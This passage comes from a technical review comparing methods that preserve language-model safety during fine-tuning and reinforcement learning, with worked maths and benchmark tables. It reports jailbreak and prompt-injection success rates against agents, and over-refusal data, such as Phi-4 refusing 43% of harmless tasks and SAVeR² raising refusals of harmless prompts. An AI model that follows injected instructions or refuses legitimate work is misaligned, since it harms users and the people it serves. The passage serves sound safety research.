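Some researchers try to find a subspace used only for safety. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, a 2026 paper, describes an approach that finds one subspace for safety and another for usefulness, then removes any overlap from the safety subspace. In the example above, this would leave the safety direction untouched when the maths gradient is (0, 1, 1). If the usefulness subspace contained the whole safety direction, the approach would remove that direction and leave nothing to protect.

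The studies also measure different objects:

- A finished weight difference adds up thousands of training steps. It mixes safety with everything else the company taught the model.
- A gradient applies to one loss at the current weights, and it can point elsewhere after the next update.
- An activation is a layer's response to a particular prompt while the weights stay fixed.

Ponkshe and colleagues make a similar point about activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations while it runs. They accept that such directions can control refusals in one model, but object to treating them as a subspace that stays stable through fine-tuning.

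How researchers construct a subspace can also make it look simpler than it is. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) takes the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts and multiplies it by five so that it dominates the decomposition. The subspace then stays fixed throughout fine-tuning. Its leading direction may well matter for safety, but the size of that direction depends partly on the researchers' choice of multiplier.

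### Safe directions that stop being safe

Even a correct subspace might protect a model only briefly. Springer and colleagues define the sensitive directions as those in which a small change in the weights alters the model's safe answers most. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, the weights after a short training time t have moved by about

−t g + ½t² (∇g)g

The first term is the initial step, and the second describes how the path curves as the gradient changes. If the gradient starts perpendicular to the sensitive directions, the first term doesn't move the weights along them, but the second still can. That movement grows with t². The loss of safe behaviour grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with t⁴. Doubling the training time would then multiply it by 16.

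Springer and colleagues call this loss of safety inevitable, but their theorem applies only if the bending is toward the sensitive directions. They couldn't measure that in a real model because the calculation takes too much compute. They did find that safety sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, though they note that this pattern is typical of neural networks and not specific to safety.

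They also tested whether an update's overlap with the sensitive directions predicts harm. In full fine-tuning, the overlap distinguished most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones. With LoRA, which Safe LoRA and AsFT both use, the relationship wasn't clear.

The argument is most worrying for methods that compute a weight subspace once. SPF recomputes its directions at every step, which is the remedy the theory suggests. However, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning data damaged safety about as much without the examples whose gradients conflict most with safety, so gradient conflict is evidently not the only cause of the damage.

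The same paper found that a model's internal representation of safety survived fine-tuning on harmless data, but the connection in the later layers between that representation and refusal broke. A researcher could therefore find an intact safety direction in the activations of a model that no longer refuses.

### Seven methods on the same tasks

If a fixed alignment subspace contained safe behaviour in general, Safe LoRA should do well against methods that don't assume one. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues made this comparison in spring 2025 in *Selective Generalization*, which tested whether a model could learn a narrow task without picking up bad behaviour elsewhere. Most of the methods could use a small set of examples of good behaviour that covered only some of the situations in the test.

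In the first setting, Qwen3-8B was trained on harmful medical advice. The aim was for it to give bad advice on medical questions but behave normally on everything else. The examples of good behaviour were about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers.

- Mixing these answers into the training data slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving them more weight improved it, but the model learned the medical task less well.
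- A KL penalty, which kept the model's outputs on the good examples close to the original model's, gave one of the two best trade-offs. The other came from direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.
- Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods in the main comparison.

The second setting involved flattery instead of harm. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using conversations in which every answer a user proposed was correct. The model got better at maths but also began to agree with users who were wrong. The examples of good behaviour showed an assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities.

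Gradient projection gave the best result here. It removes from each task gradient the part along the gradient of the good examples. The KL penalty and a penalty on changes to the model's internal activations also looked promising. Safe LoRA did so poorly that the researchers left it off the graph. The differences between the other methods are uncertain because the confidence intervals were wide even with six training runs.

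Azarbal and colleagues suggest that the difference between an aligned model and its base captures refusals but not resistance to flattery, and that alignment training may even increase flattery. That would explain the second result without implying that Safe LoRA fails at its original purpose. The comparison does show that one subspace can't represent good behaviour in general.

Gradient projection and the KL penalty have a similar limitation, because they protect only what the examples cover. In the flattery experiments, the model agreed with wrong answers about common divisors unless the examples corrected answers of that kind, and corrections on more distant subjects didn't prevent this.

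### The control that would settle much of the dispute

A projection can reduce harm by removing harmful directions or by making the update smaller. A random projection of the same size shows how much the smaller update contributes. In the Llama-2 results from Ponkshe and colleagues, keeping a random half of the directions removed 75% of the rise in harmfulness and half the gain in accuracy, although the directions were chosen without any information about safety. Without this control, researchers testing a defence could easily attribute a similar fall in harm to their safety subspace when the smaller update might explain it.

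The defence papers differ in whether they include one:

| Method | Comparison with a random projection |
|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | None among its main comparisons |
| AsFT | None among its main comparisons |
| GuardSpace | Yes, and the random projector gave no protection |
| SPF | None in the experiments |

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested GuardSpace with both their own projector and a random one. The result is the best evidence in this group that the choice of directions matters.

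For Safe LoRA, the control would change the same layers and keep the same share of each update's squared length, but choose the directions at random. This control is especially important for Safe LoRA's faster formula, which may shrink nearly the whole update. If the random version did equally well on both harm and accuracy, the aligned and base weights would be contributing only the amount of shrinkage. The experiments with leading and random directions suggest that the random version might do better.

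SPF would probably pass a simple version of the test. Its convergence proof treats the safety subspace as random, and under that assumption removing ten directions from a matrix with 4,096 rows reduces an update's squared length by only about 0.24% on average. SPF stopped nearly all attacks, which such a small random cut is unlikely to do. But the real safety directions conflict with the task gradient, so SPF may remove much more than 0.24%. A fair control would remove as much of each update as SPF does, at the same training steps, and compare both attack success and maths accuracy.

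## How good must the reference be?

Even a projection that perfectly separated safety from every other skill could preserve only the safety that the reference model already had. Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested SPF on three models. Before any fine-tuning, they measured attack success rates of 1.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 12.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 23.6% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3.

### What SPF kept and what it improved

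The table gives attack success rates before fine-tuning and after five passes through three kinds of training data.

| Model | Before | Harmful data, ordinary training | Harmful data, SPF | Maths, SPF | Code, SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 24.0% | 1.8% | 4.2% |

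On the harmful data, SPF prevented more than 99% of the damage in all three models, but the resulting Mistral model was about 13 times as likely as the Llama model to answer a harmful request. The share of safety that a defence recovers is therefore a poor indicator of whether the final model is safe.

On maths and code, SPF left the models much safer than before, which is evidence against the view that preservation keeps every fault. SPF lets through task gradients that agree with the safety gradient, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement to these gradients. Gradients from harmful examples strongly oppose the safety gradient, so on that data SPF can do little more than keep a model as safe as it was at the start.

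SPF uses its one written refusal only to block steps, so any improvement depends on what the task data contains. The models kept their accuracy on maths and general knowledge, but those tests don't show whether the models began to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

How good a reference looks also depends on the attack used to test it. The original Llama looks almost faultless when tested only with direct requests, but AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that searches for its own jailbreak strategies, succeeded against it 36.6% of the time. The attack succeeded 82.7% of the time against Qwen and 96.9% against Mistral. After code training with SPF, the rates fell to 12.9% for Llama, 25.8% for Qwen and 33.6% for Mistral.

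### Hazards outside the reference's training

A language model can also work as an *agent*, using tools to open files, make payments or change settings. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety in conversation doesn't reliably carry over to agents. It cites earlier findings that models often refuse a harmful request in chat but comply when the same task involves tools. Harm can also build up over several steps that each look acceptable.

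They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also one of the SPF models. Before their training, it refused 74% of openly malicious agent tasks. It did worse against *prompt injection*, where an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads. These attacks succeeded 55% of the time when the instructions were in the user's prompt and 40% when they were in a tool's response or the agent's surroundings. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 12.1% figure for chat, because the tasks and scoring differ. Still, they show that holding Qwen at its chat refusal rate would leave serious risks in tool use.

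If alignment training never taught the model to distrust a tool's output, a subspace method has no such distrust to preserve. The weight difference that Safe LoRA uses would not contain that distrust, just as it did not seem to contain resistance to flattery.

A reference model can also be too cautious. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused 94% of the malicious agent tasks, but also 43% of harmless tasks that differed from them only in intent. Preserving its behaviour would preserve the mistaken refusals along with the correct ones.

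To correct such faults, Agarwal and colleagues use a new judge, a language model that compares pairs of an agent's runs on the same task and picks the safer and more appropriate one. It can therefore prefer an immediate refusal to one that comes after the agent has followed a planted instruction. Their method, MOSAIC, trains the agent to plan, check the plan for risks when necessary, and then act or refuse. For Qwen, the success rates of the two kinds of injection fell to 42% and 33%. After training, Phi-4 refused only 19% of harmless tasks, but the success rates of the injection attacks on it rose from 19% to 28% and from 28% to 39%.

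### SPACE: loosening the tie to a bad baseline

An explicit safety cost provides another way to detect a reference model's faults during training. If that is enough to keep the policy safe, a poor reference should mainly slow training or reduce performance. Robotics researchers have tried several ways of combining explicit costs with reference models, so we can check this against their results.

Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, start with a baseline policy that may break the cost budget, do the task badly, or both. It might come from a human demonstration or an earlier task. Their algorithm, SPACE, makes each update in three steps:

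1. Change the policy to raise expected reward, within a trust region.
2. Project the result onto the nearest policy whose expected cumulative divergence from the baseline is at most h.
3. Project that onto the nearest policy whose expected cost is within the budget d.

The limit h starts small, so the baseline has a strong influence early on. Whenever cost has risen or reward has fallen since the previous policy, SPACE loosens the limit:

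h ← h + v(J_c − d)²

Here J_c is the policy's cost and v is a constant.

The fast-or-slow robot shows why h has to change. Its budget lets it act fast at most 25% of the time. For simplicity, let the distance from the baseline be the difference between how often the robot and the baseline act fast. If the baseline always acts fast and h is 0.2, the second step requires at least 80% fast decisions and the third at most 25%. No policy satisfies both until h reaches 0.75. If the baseline always acts slowly and h is 0.1, the robot is safe, but its expected reward can't exceed 4.6, compared with 5.5 for the best policy within the budget.

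Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough increase in h makes the two sets of policies overlap, but they acknowledge that h may never grow enough to include the best policy. For example, under their update rule, h does not increase when a policy's cost exactly equals the budget, however low its reward. They suggest running SPACE again with the learned policy as the new baseline.

SPACE also provably gets within ε of a point where small permitted changes no longer improve the reward, and the number of updates this takes grows no faster than 1/ε². The proof assumes that both sets are convex, which may not be true for the weights of a neural network, and the point SPACE reaches may not be the best policy.

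#### Unsafe and unproductive baselines

In two simulated tasks, SPACE learned to meet the cost budget with either of two baselines, one that earned more reward but exceeded the budget and one that had almost no cost. The first task was to gather green apples while limiting the number of red ones, and the second was to move in a wide circle while staying inside a smaller safe area. The unsafe baseline led to faster progress early in training, and the cautious one led to faster progress later.

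A third kind of baseline came from a person playing a car-racing game. This baseline earned very little reward, and the policy stayed close to it at first but moved away later. Competing methods that gave the baseline a fixed weight kept moving towards it, which lowered their reward.

Across five tasks, SPACE was the only method tested that always satisfied the constraints, and it averaged 40% more reward with a tenth of the violations. In the circle task, adapting h gave 2.3 times as much reward as keeping it fixed. These results support the idea that, with a cost function, a poor reference mainly affects speed and performance.

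But an agent can cause harm while it learns how bad its baseline is. Yang and colleagues report that SPACE satisfied the constraints at least twice as fast as the alternatives, which implies that its early policies violated them.

### A prior that must already be safe

Wendl and colleagues aim to stay within the budget throughout training, and so they ask more of the reference. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy called the *prior*, which comes from a simulator or from recorded data. Before carrying out an action a that the learned policy proposes in state s, it checks whether

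cost so far + γᵗQ(s, a) < d

Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the prior. It is computed with a learned model of how the robot moves, plus a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. If the discounted sum of the cost so far and Q reaches the budget d, the prior chooses the action instead. With a budget of 25, a cost so far of 10 and no discounting, SOOPER would allow an action with an estimate of 12 but not one with an estimate of 16.

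The learned policy can take risks in simulated runs inside the model. Each run ends when the prior would take over, and the policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would then earn. This encourages the policy to act without the prior whenever it can safely do better. A bonus for visiting uncertain states helps the model improve, so SOOPER can gradually allow more actions.

#### The guarantee and its assumptions

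Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. They also show that the total reward lost over N episodes, compared with the best safe policy, is at most a multiple of Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ measures how much could be learned about the robot's dynamics from the data. If Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), the average reward lost per episode goes to zero.

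The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The random disturbances are Gaussian, and the dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly at rates with known limits.
- The true dynamics lie within the range that the learned model considers plausible.
- The prior meets the budget under every plausible version of the initial model. In every state, its expected future cost is also no higher than that of the best safe policy.

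The last assumption is demanding. The prior can earn very little reward, but it must be at least as safe as the best policy in every state, including those it would never enter on its own.

#### How productive the prior has to be

In five simulated tasks, the priors were trained under different dynamics from those in the test. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training in all five, and it earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. The researchers also trained it on a physical race car driving around three tyres. In five runs, the car stayed within the budget while its reward rose to about twice the prior's.

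On one Safety Gym task, SOOPER reached the best performance from each of three priors, even the most cautious. In another test by Wendl and colleagues, a method whose backup simply braked also kept the robot safe, but it learned more slowly than SOOPER. Robots that didn't start with the prior's skills failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, whichever backup they had.

All three priors in the comparison were conservative, so it doesn't show what an unsafe prior would do. SOOPER's rule suggests that an unsafe prior would remove the method's safety guarantee, whereas a merely unproductive one would only slow learning. Suppose the budget is 25 and the prior's expected cost is 40. The estimate would usually exceed the budget from the first step, so SOOPER would hand control to the prior and incur a cost of about 40. The cost function would reveal the problem, but SOOPER would have no safer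 policy to fall back on.

### PACT: the closest policy that meets written costs

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, begin with a robot policy that already has useful skills but sometimes breaks physical limits. It is a *diffusion policy*, which starts with random numbers and removes the noise step by step until a movement remains. They assume that nobody has access to the original demonstrations or to a reward for the task, so they look for the policy π that

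minimises E[KL(π ‖ μ)] subject to E[c_k] ≤ d_k for every k

Here μ is the pretrained policy. It supplies the skill, and the written costs c_k define safety. With fixed Lagrange multipliers, the solution in each state is

π\*(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) · exp(−Σ λ_k c_k(s, a))

Suppose the pretrained policy takes a path that hits an obstacle 90% of the time and a clear path 10% of the time, and each collision has a safety cost of 1. A multiplier of λ = 3 reduces the collision rate to 31%, and λ = 5 reduces it to 6%. But if the pretrained policy takes the clear path only once in 10,000 attempts, the collision rate is still 98.5% with λ = 5. If it never takes the clear path, no value of λ helps. Safety costs can therefore make a reference's existing safe movements more frequent much more easily than they can add ones it lacks.

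PACT needs costs with a gradient, which shows how to change a movement to make it safer. Knowing only whether the arm hit something isn't enough. Calculating these costs often requires exact object positions, so Wu and colleagues use them only in training. They train a second diffusion policy to reproduce the corrected behaviour, so the deployed robot needs neither the positions nor a filter.

Without a reward, changing the policy too abruptly can also destroy the robot's skill. The new policy leads the robot into unfamiliar situations, where it performs badly, and nothing in the training helps it recover. PACT therefore applies the costs in stages and keeps each new policy close to the previous one. With ten equal stages and λ = 3, each stage multiplies the relative weight of the colliding path by about 0.74. Together, the ten stages have the same effect as applying the full λ at once.

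Wu and colleagues prove that the weighted cost never rises from one stage to the next if training solves each stage's problem. This doesn't guarantee that the cost ends up within the budget, because that also depends on the multipliers.

In simulated and physical tasks, they report 31.0% fewer safety violations on average and a 30.7% increase in task success. If the first figure is relative to the pretrained policy, more than two thirds of the violations remain. The gain in success is striking because the method uses no task reward. The costs probably supplied some of the information that a reward would have given. In one task, fitting a graphics card with millimetre precision, a misaligned movement can both exceed a physical limit and fail the task.

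### When only the reference defines safety

Suppose the fast-or-slow robot has a baseline that always acts fast, a limit h of 0.2 on distance from that baseline, and no cost function. Any policy within the limit acts fast at least 80% of the time. Its expected cost under the omitted cost function is at least 3.2, more than three times the omitted budget. The policy still counts as safe because distance from the baseline is the only safety measure left.

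The SPF experiment on harmful data comes close to testing this case. The researchers applied the same method to three references of very different quality, and each model ended within half a percentage point of where it began. SPF had one written refusal, but only a separate test on other harmful requests showed that Mistral answered nearly a quarter of them.

The extra information can be a label that marks failures, such as a fallen robot or a dropped object, instead of a detailed cost function. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses only such a label. A robot first practises where failures do little damage, and a safety critic learns to estimate how likely each action is to lead to failure. When the robot learns a new task, the method excludes actions whose estimated risk is above a threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues report fewer safety incidents than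 with earlier methods in navigation, four-legged walking and handling objects. Because the label defines safety, the robot's first policy doesn't have to be safe, but the critic needs examples of failure to learn from.

Any such signal exposes only the faults it measures. In SPACE's racing task, the budget allowed the driver to brake at most five times, to encourage a smooth ride. A baseline that crashed at every bend without ever braking would have met that budget.

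Engineers can sometimes prove a robot's reference safe in advance instead of relying on experience, as with SCPO's backup controller. There is no comparable proof of general safety for language models, but developers can test several candidates before choosing one. If the model will use tools, those tests would also have to include malicious agent tasks and prompt injection.

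## Costs, KL penalties and projections in reinforcement learning of language models

Most reinforcement learning of language models already uses a reference model, because the training objective includes a KL penalty:

maximise E[reward] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref. If the reference refuses harmful requests, a policy that stays close to it should refuse them too.

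### What a KL limit can promise

Take one harmful prompt. Suppose the reference gives a harmful answer with probability q, and the trained policy does so with probability p. Sorting all possible responses into two groups, harmful and harmless, can't increase the KL divergence, so

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

As a function of p, the left side is zero and flat at p = q. Its second derivative is 1/[p(1 − p)], which is never below 4, so the left side is at least 2(p − q)². Rearranging gives *Pinsker's inequality*:

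|p − q| ≤ √(KL/2)

If the KL divergence on this prompt is at most 0.02, Pinsker's inequality implies that no event's probability can change by more than 0.10, so a 2% rate of harmful answers can rise to at most 12%. Pinsker's inequality is loose for rare events, and solving the two-outcome KL formula exactly gives a limit of about 5.4%. Unlike a cost budget, a KL limit covers every kind of harm, including kinds that nobody defined.

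But the 0.02 must be the divergence between distributions over whole responses, and some training algorithms average the penalty over tokens. An average of 0.02 per token adds up to 4 over a 200-token response. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in probability to 1.41, which rules out nothing because a probability can't change by more than 1.

A KL penalty is also a weaker constraint than a limit on the KL divergence. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the policy that maximises the penalised objective must score at least as well on it as the reference does, so its average KL divergence can't exceed 1/β. Guaranteeing an average of at most 0.02 this way requires β = 50. With this β, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only 1.02, so a model that solves 50% of its problems would improve to 50.5%.

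The KL penalty is an average over the training prompts, which may include few harmful ones or none. Suppose 1% of them are harmful and the policy hasn't changed on the rest. An average of 0.02 allows a KL divergence of 2 on each harmful prompt, enough to raise the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 67%. If all the training prompts are maths problems, the penalty measures only changes in how the model answers those. The same weights also produce its refusals, so training can change them without affecting the penalty. Developers can add harmful prompts to the penalty, but it then protects the model's behaviour only on similar prompts, as Azarbal and colleagues found in their experiments on flattery.

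### Safety under rewards for maths and code

Reinforcement learning on maths and code seems to do less damage than these calculations allow. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

Their theory treats a response as a choice among a finite number of paths, such as refusing or writing a program. Each path r has a fixed probability of success g(r) and a fixed probability of being safe s(r), and training changes only how often the model takes each path. The best policy under the KL penalty is then

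p\*(r) ∝ p_ref(r) · w(r), where w(r) = exp(g(r)/β)

and the change in the rate of safe responses is at most

|Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

with both terms calculated under the reference policy. (The published proof presents this as an upper bound, but under these assumptions it is the exact change.) If success and safety are statistically independent across paths, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

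Independence fails when the reward favours an unsafe path. Suppose a user asks for a program that secretly records keystrokes, and the reference model refuses 98% of the time and writes a working program 2% of the time. If working programs earn a reward of 1 and refusals earn 0, the share of harmful responses rises to 5% with a KL coefficient of β = 1 and to 99.8% with β = 0.1. If every response to the prompt earns 0, the share stays at 2%. The result should therefore fail first in training on security tasks, or on any other task where caution lowers the reward.

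Cho and colleagues also prove a bound for the case without independence, but it is often too loose to help. If the reference model succeeds with probability p and training moves all the probability onto the successful paths, the bound on the change in safety is √(1/p − 1). This is at least 1 when p is 50% or less, so the bound doesn't rule out a complete loss of safety.

The theory makes two other assumptions that are doubtful for real networks. The first is that training changes only how often the model takes each path, not what it writes along that path. The second is that the model reaches the best policy on every prompt, including harmful prompts it never sees in training.

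Cho and colleagues tested models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after training. On average, RLVR lowered the share of harmful responses by 3.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.8 points. These averages combine very different starting models, as the results on the largest set, which has 1,000 prompts, show. The percentages for that set are shares of harmful responses.

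| Starting model | Before | After RLVR | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5%, 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 17.1% (maths), 14.9% (code) | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 28.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | 52.6%, 38.0% | – |

The improvement on this set comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful responses to most of the prompts before training. The share of harmful responses rose in the other four runs, and the increase for the 32-billion-parameter model is too large to be chance. RLVR did far less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but the claim that it "maintains safety" is too strong for the models that were safest to begin with. The gap between the two methods may also partly reflect the training data, because the two fine-tuned models were existing ones trained on their own data.

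The KL penalty probably doesn't explain why the damage was small. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the larger one, so the objective alone guarantees only that the average KL divergence stays below 10,000 and 1,000 respectively. A likelier reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, which pushes it less far from its usual behaviour.

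### What safety training costs

Other developers use reinforcement learning to make a model safer, and they worry instead that the training will reduce its general ability. Researchers call this loss the *alignment tax*.

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The model's safety score on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, rose from 56.6% to 99.9%. But its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 67.3% to 43.3%, and its score on a test with deliberately misleading wording fell from 46.3% to 34.5%.

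Safety training doesn't always reduce reasoning accuracy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained four reasoning models for safety with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). This algorithm samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each one according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 67.7% to 63.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, but rose from 76.1% to 78.1% for Qwen3-8B.

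A KL penalty can limit the loss, but here the reference model is the one that needs correcting, so the penalty works against the safety training.

### NSPO: safety updates that avoid general ability

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, drop the KL penalty and use a projection instead. Their method, NSPO, reverses the protection in Safe LoRA and GuardSpace. The subspace represents general ability, which safety training must leave alone, and safety comes from an explicit reward. It works as follows:

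1. Run 1,000 prompts about common sense, maths and code through the original model, and record the inputs to each layer.
2. Build a projector P onto the null space of these inputs, as GuardSpace does, treating eigenvalues below 0.0005 as zero.
3. Sample a group of responses to each safety prompt and have Llama-Guard-4-12B, a model trained to detect unsafe text, supply the rewards.
4. Compute the GRPO gradient G for each weight matrix W, and update W with GP instead of G.

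As with GuardSpace, each layer's output on the recorded inputs stays almost unchanged, and the guarantee covers only those inputs.

Niu and colleagues also prove that the projected gradient never points against the safety objective, but their proof allows it to be zero. If safety training needed only directions that general ability also uses, the model would learn nothing from NSPO.

Their experiments show this conflict in a milder form. When they increased the number of general prompts from 500 to 2,000, the model kept more of its ability but became less safe, which they attribute to a smaller null space. Raising the eigenvalue cut-off had the opposite effect because it let safety training use more directions. GuardSpace's results showed no such trade-off when it used more prompts.

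Niu and colleagues trained the same models with GRPO using NSPO's projection, a KL penalty, or neither. With neither, the models became safe but lost much of their ability. With the KL penalty, they kept their ability but were much less safe. With NSPO, they did well on both. The main text gives the KL coefficient β as 0.1 and the appendix gives 0.001, so it is unclear how strong the penalty was. If β was 0.1, a weaker penalty might have given a better balance. NSPO was also faster, taking 102 seconds per step for Qwen compared with 129 for the KL penalty, probably because it doesn't run a reference model.

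#### NSPO against Safe RLHF

Niu and colleagues also ran Safe RLHF, the Lagrangian method with a learned cost. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first seven rows are attack success rates, where lower is better, and the rest measure ability, where higher is better.

| Test | Before training | Safe RLHF | NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.3% | 6.6% | 0.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.0% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
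| HarmBench | 13.8% | 32.3% | 0.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.0% | 25.0% | 0.7% |
| SORRY-Bench | 41.9% | 38.0% | 19.5% |
| HarmfulQA | 3.3% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| ALERT | 8.6% | 15.2% | 0.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.7% | 70.8% | 71.7% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 27.7% | 18.7% | 27.7% |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 94.4% | 57.0% | 94.3% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 81.7% | 75.3% | 82.0% |
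| MATH (competition maths) | 74.8% | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 37.8% | 22.2% | 39.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 24.1% | 21.8% | 24.1% |

NSPO did better than Safe RLHF on all fourteen tests, mostly by a wide margin. But Safe RLHF made the model less safe on five of the seven safety tests, which suggests that something went wrong with the baseline. In the original experiments, Safe RLHF had made Alpaca-7B much safer. Niu and colleagues ran Safe RLHF with the hyperparameters from its public code, which may not suit a newer and much safer starting model.

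The two methods also used different safety signals. Safe RLHF learned its cost from the PKU-SafeRLHF labels, while NSPO used Llama Guard to score each new response. DPO on the PKU-SafeRLHF labels also failed to help, raising the attack success rate on HarmBench to 18.3%, so the labels may be a large part of the problem. A fairer comparison would use Llama Guard scores as the cost in Safe RLHF, to show whether a Lagrange multiplier does worse than a projection.

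BFPO, which trains on helpfulness and safety preferences together, was a stronger competitor. Its attack success rate on HarmBench was 11.3%, but it solved 83.9% of the GSM8K problems, slightly more than NSPO. None of the fourteen tests measures refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the comparison doesn't show whether NSPO made Qwen overcautious.

### OGPSA: protecting a few gradients

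Sun, Zhang and colleagues represent general ability by gradients instead of activations. Their method, OGPSA, has two small reference sets of about 200 examples each, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness:

1. Every few steps, compute the gradient of the model's loss on each reference set.
2. Turn these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of U.
3. At each training step, compute the safety gradient g and remove the part that lies in their span, leaving g − UUᵀg.
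4. Update the weights with what remains.

To first order, a small change Δ in the weights changes a reference loss by the inner product of Δ with that loss's gradient. OGPSA makes this product zero. Sun, Zhang and colleagues note that this result holds only locally and for the chosen losses, so it doesn't guarantee that other abilities survive.

The OGPSA experiments cover supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but not reinforcement learning that samples new responses during training. The update rule would also work in that setting, although noisier gradients could make the subspace less reliable.

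Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that OGPSA raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average gain from 34.0% to 42.7% when they applied supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The average gain is the mean of the relative changes on ten tests, so a test with very low scores can dominate it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the score was 0.5% with ordinary safety training and 3.0% with OGPSA. This difference accounts for 7.5 points of the 8.8-point increase.

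OGPSA raised Qwen's IFEval score from 51.9% to 64.0%, almost its original level, and its StrongREJECT safety score from 95.5% to 97.1%. Llama regained some of its ability at the expense of some safety. Its IFEval score rose from 43.3% to 57.7%, but its safety scores fell from 99.9% to 94.5% on StrongREJECT and from 59.4% to 45.8% on WildChat.

OGPSA's results depend heavily on how often it recomputes the subspace. With DPO on Qwen, computing the subspace once gave a SimpleQA score of 1.5%, no better than training without OGPSA. Recomputing it every five steps raised the score to 3.4%. This fits Springer and colleagues' argument that a fixed subspace stops protecting a model as its weights change.

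### SAVeR²: removing only the conflict

OGPSA removes everything along the reference gradients, even when the safety update would have improved general ability. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, remove only what conflicts. If g_s is the safety gradient and g_r the gradient for reasoning tasks, they use

g_s − [min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r

For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (2, 3), the two do not conflict, so SAVeR² leaves g_s unchanged, whereas OGPSA would reduce it to (0, 3). SPF applies the same test with the roles reversed, so swapping g_s and g_r in this formula would give a version of SPF for reinforcement learning.

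The models in this study write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can contain harmful details even when the answer is a refusal. SAVeR² therefore starts with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on 100 examples, then uses GRPO with four safety rewards:

- whether the reasoning correctly assesses the request's intent
- whether both the reasoning and the answer are free of harmful content
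- whether the answer follows from the safety assessment
- whether the answer offers safe, useful advice

GPT-4o assigns these rewards using written guidelines for each prompt, so the safety signal is another model's judgement. The paper calls the rewards verifiable, but a program cannot check them the way it can check arithmetic.

A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average score on the safety tests rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, compared with 78.7% for GRPO with a single safety reward. Its average score on maths, code and general knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%.

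The projection helped less than its description suggests. Before safety training, the model solved 39.8% of 166 programming problems. After safety training, it solved 32.5% without the projection and 33.7% with it, a difference of two problems. The projection helped more on MATH-500, raising accuracy from 90.6% to 93.1%. A proof bounds the total loss of reasoning reward, but the bound grows with every training step. Neither the proof nor the results fully support the paper's claim to eliminate the alignment tax.

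SAVeR² also chooses which reasoning examples to protect, keeping those in each batch that conflict least with the safety gradient so that the projection removes less of that gradient. This weakens protection for the discarded examples, which are the ones that the safety update would harm most.

Projection against maths and code gradients doesn't keep a model willing to answer harmless questions. On three sets of harmless prompts, the model refused 4.7% on average before SAVeR² and 47.7% after. When Sun, Liu and colleagues added harmless prompts and rewards for answering them, the refusal rate fell to 22.3%, but the average score on two safety tests also fell, from 99.0% to 96.1%.

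### A KL penalty on harmless prompts only

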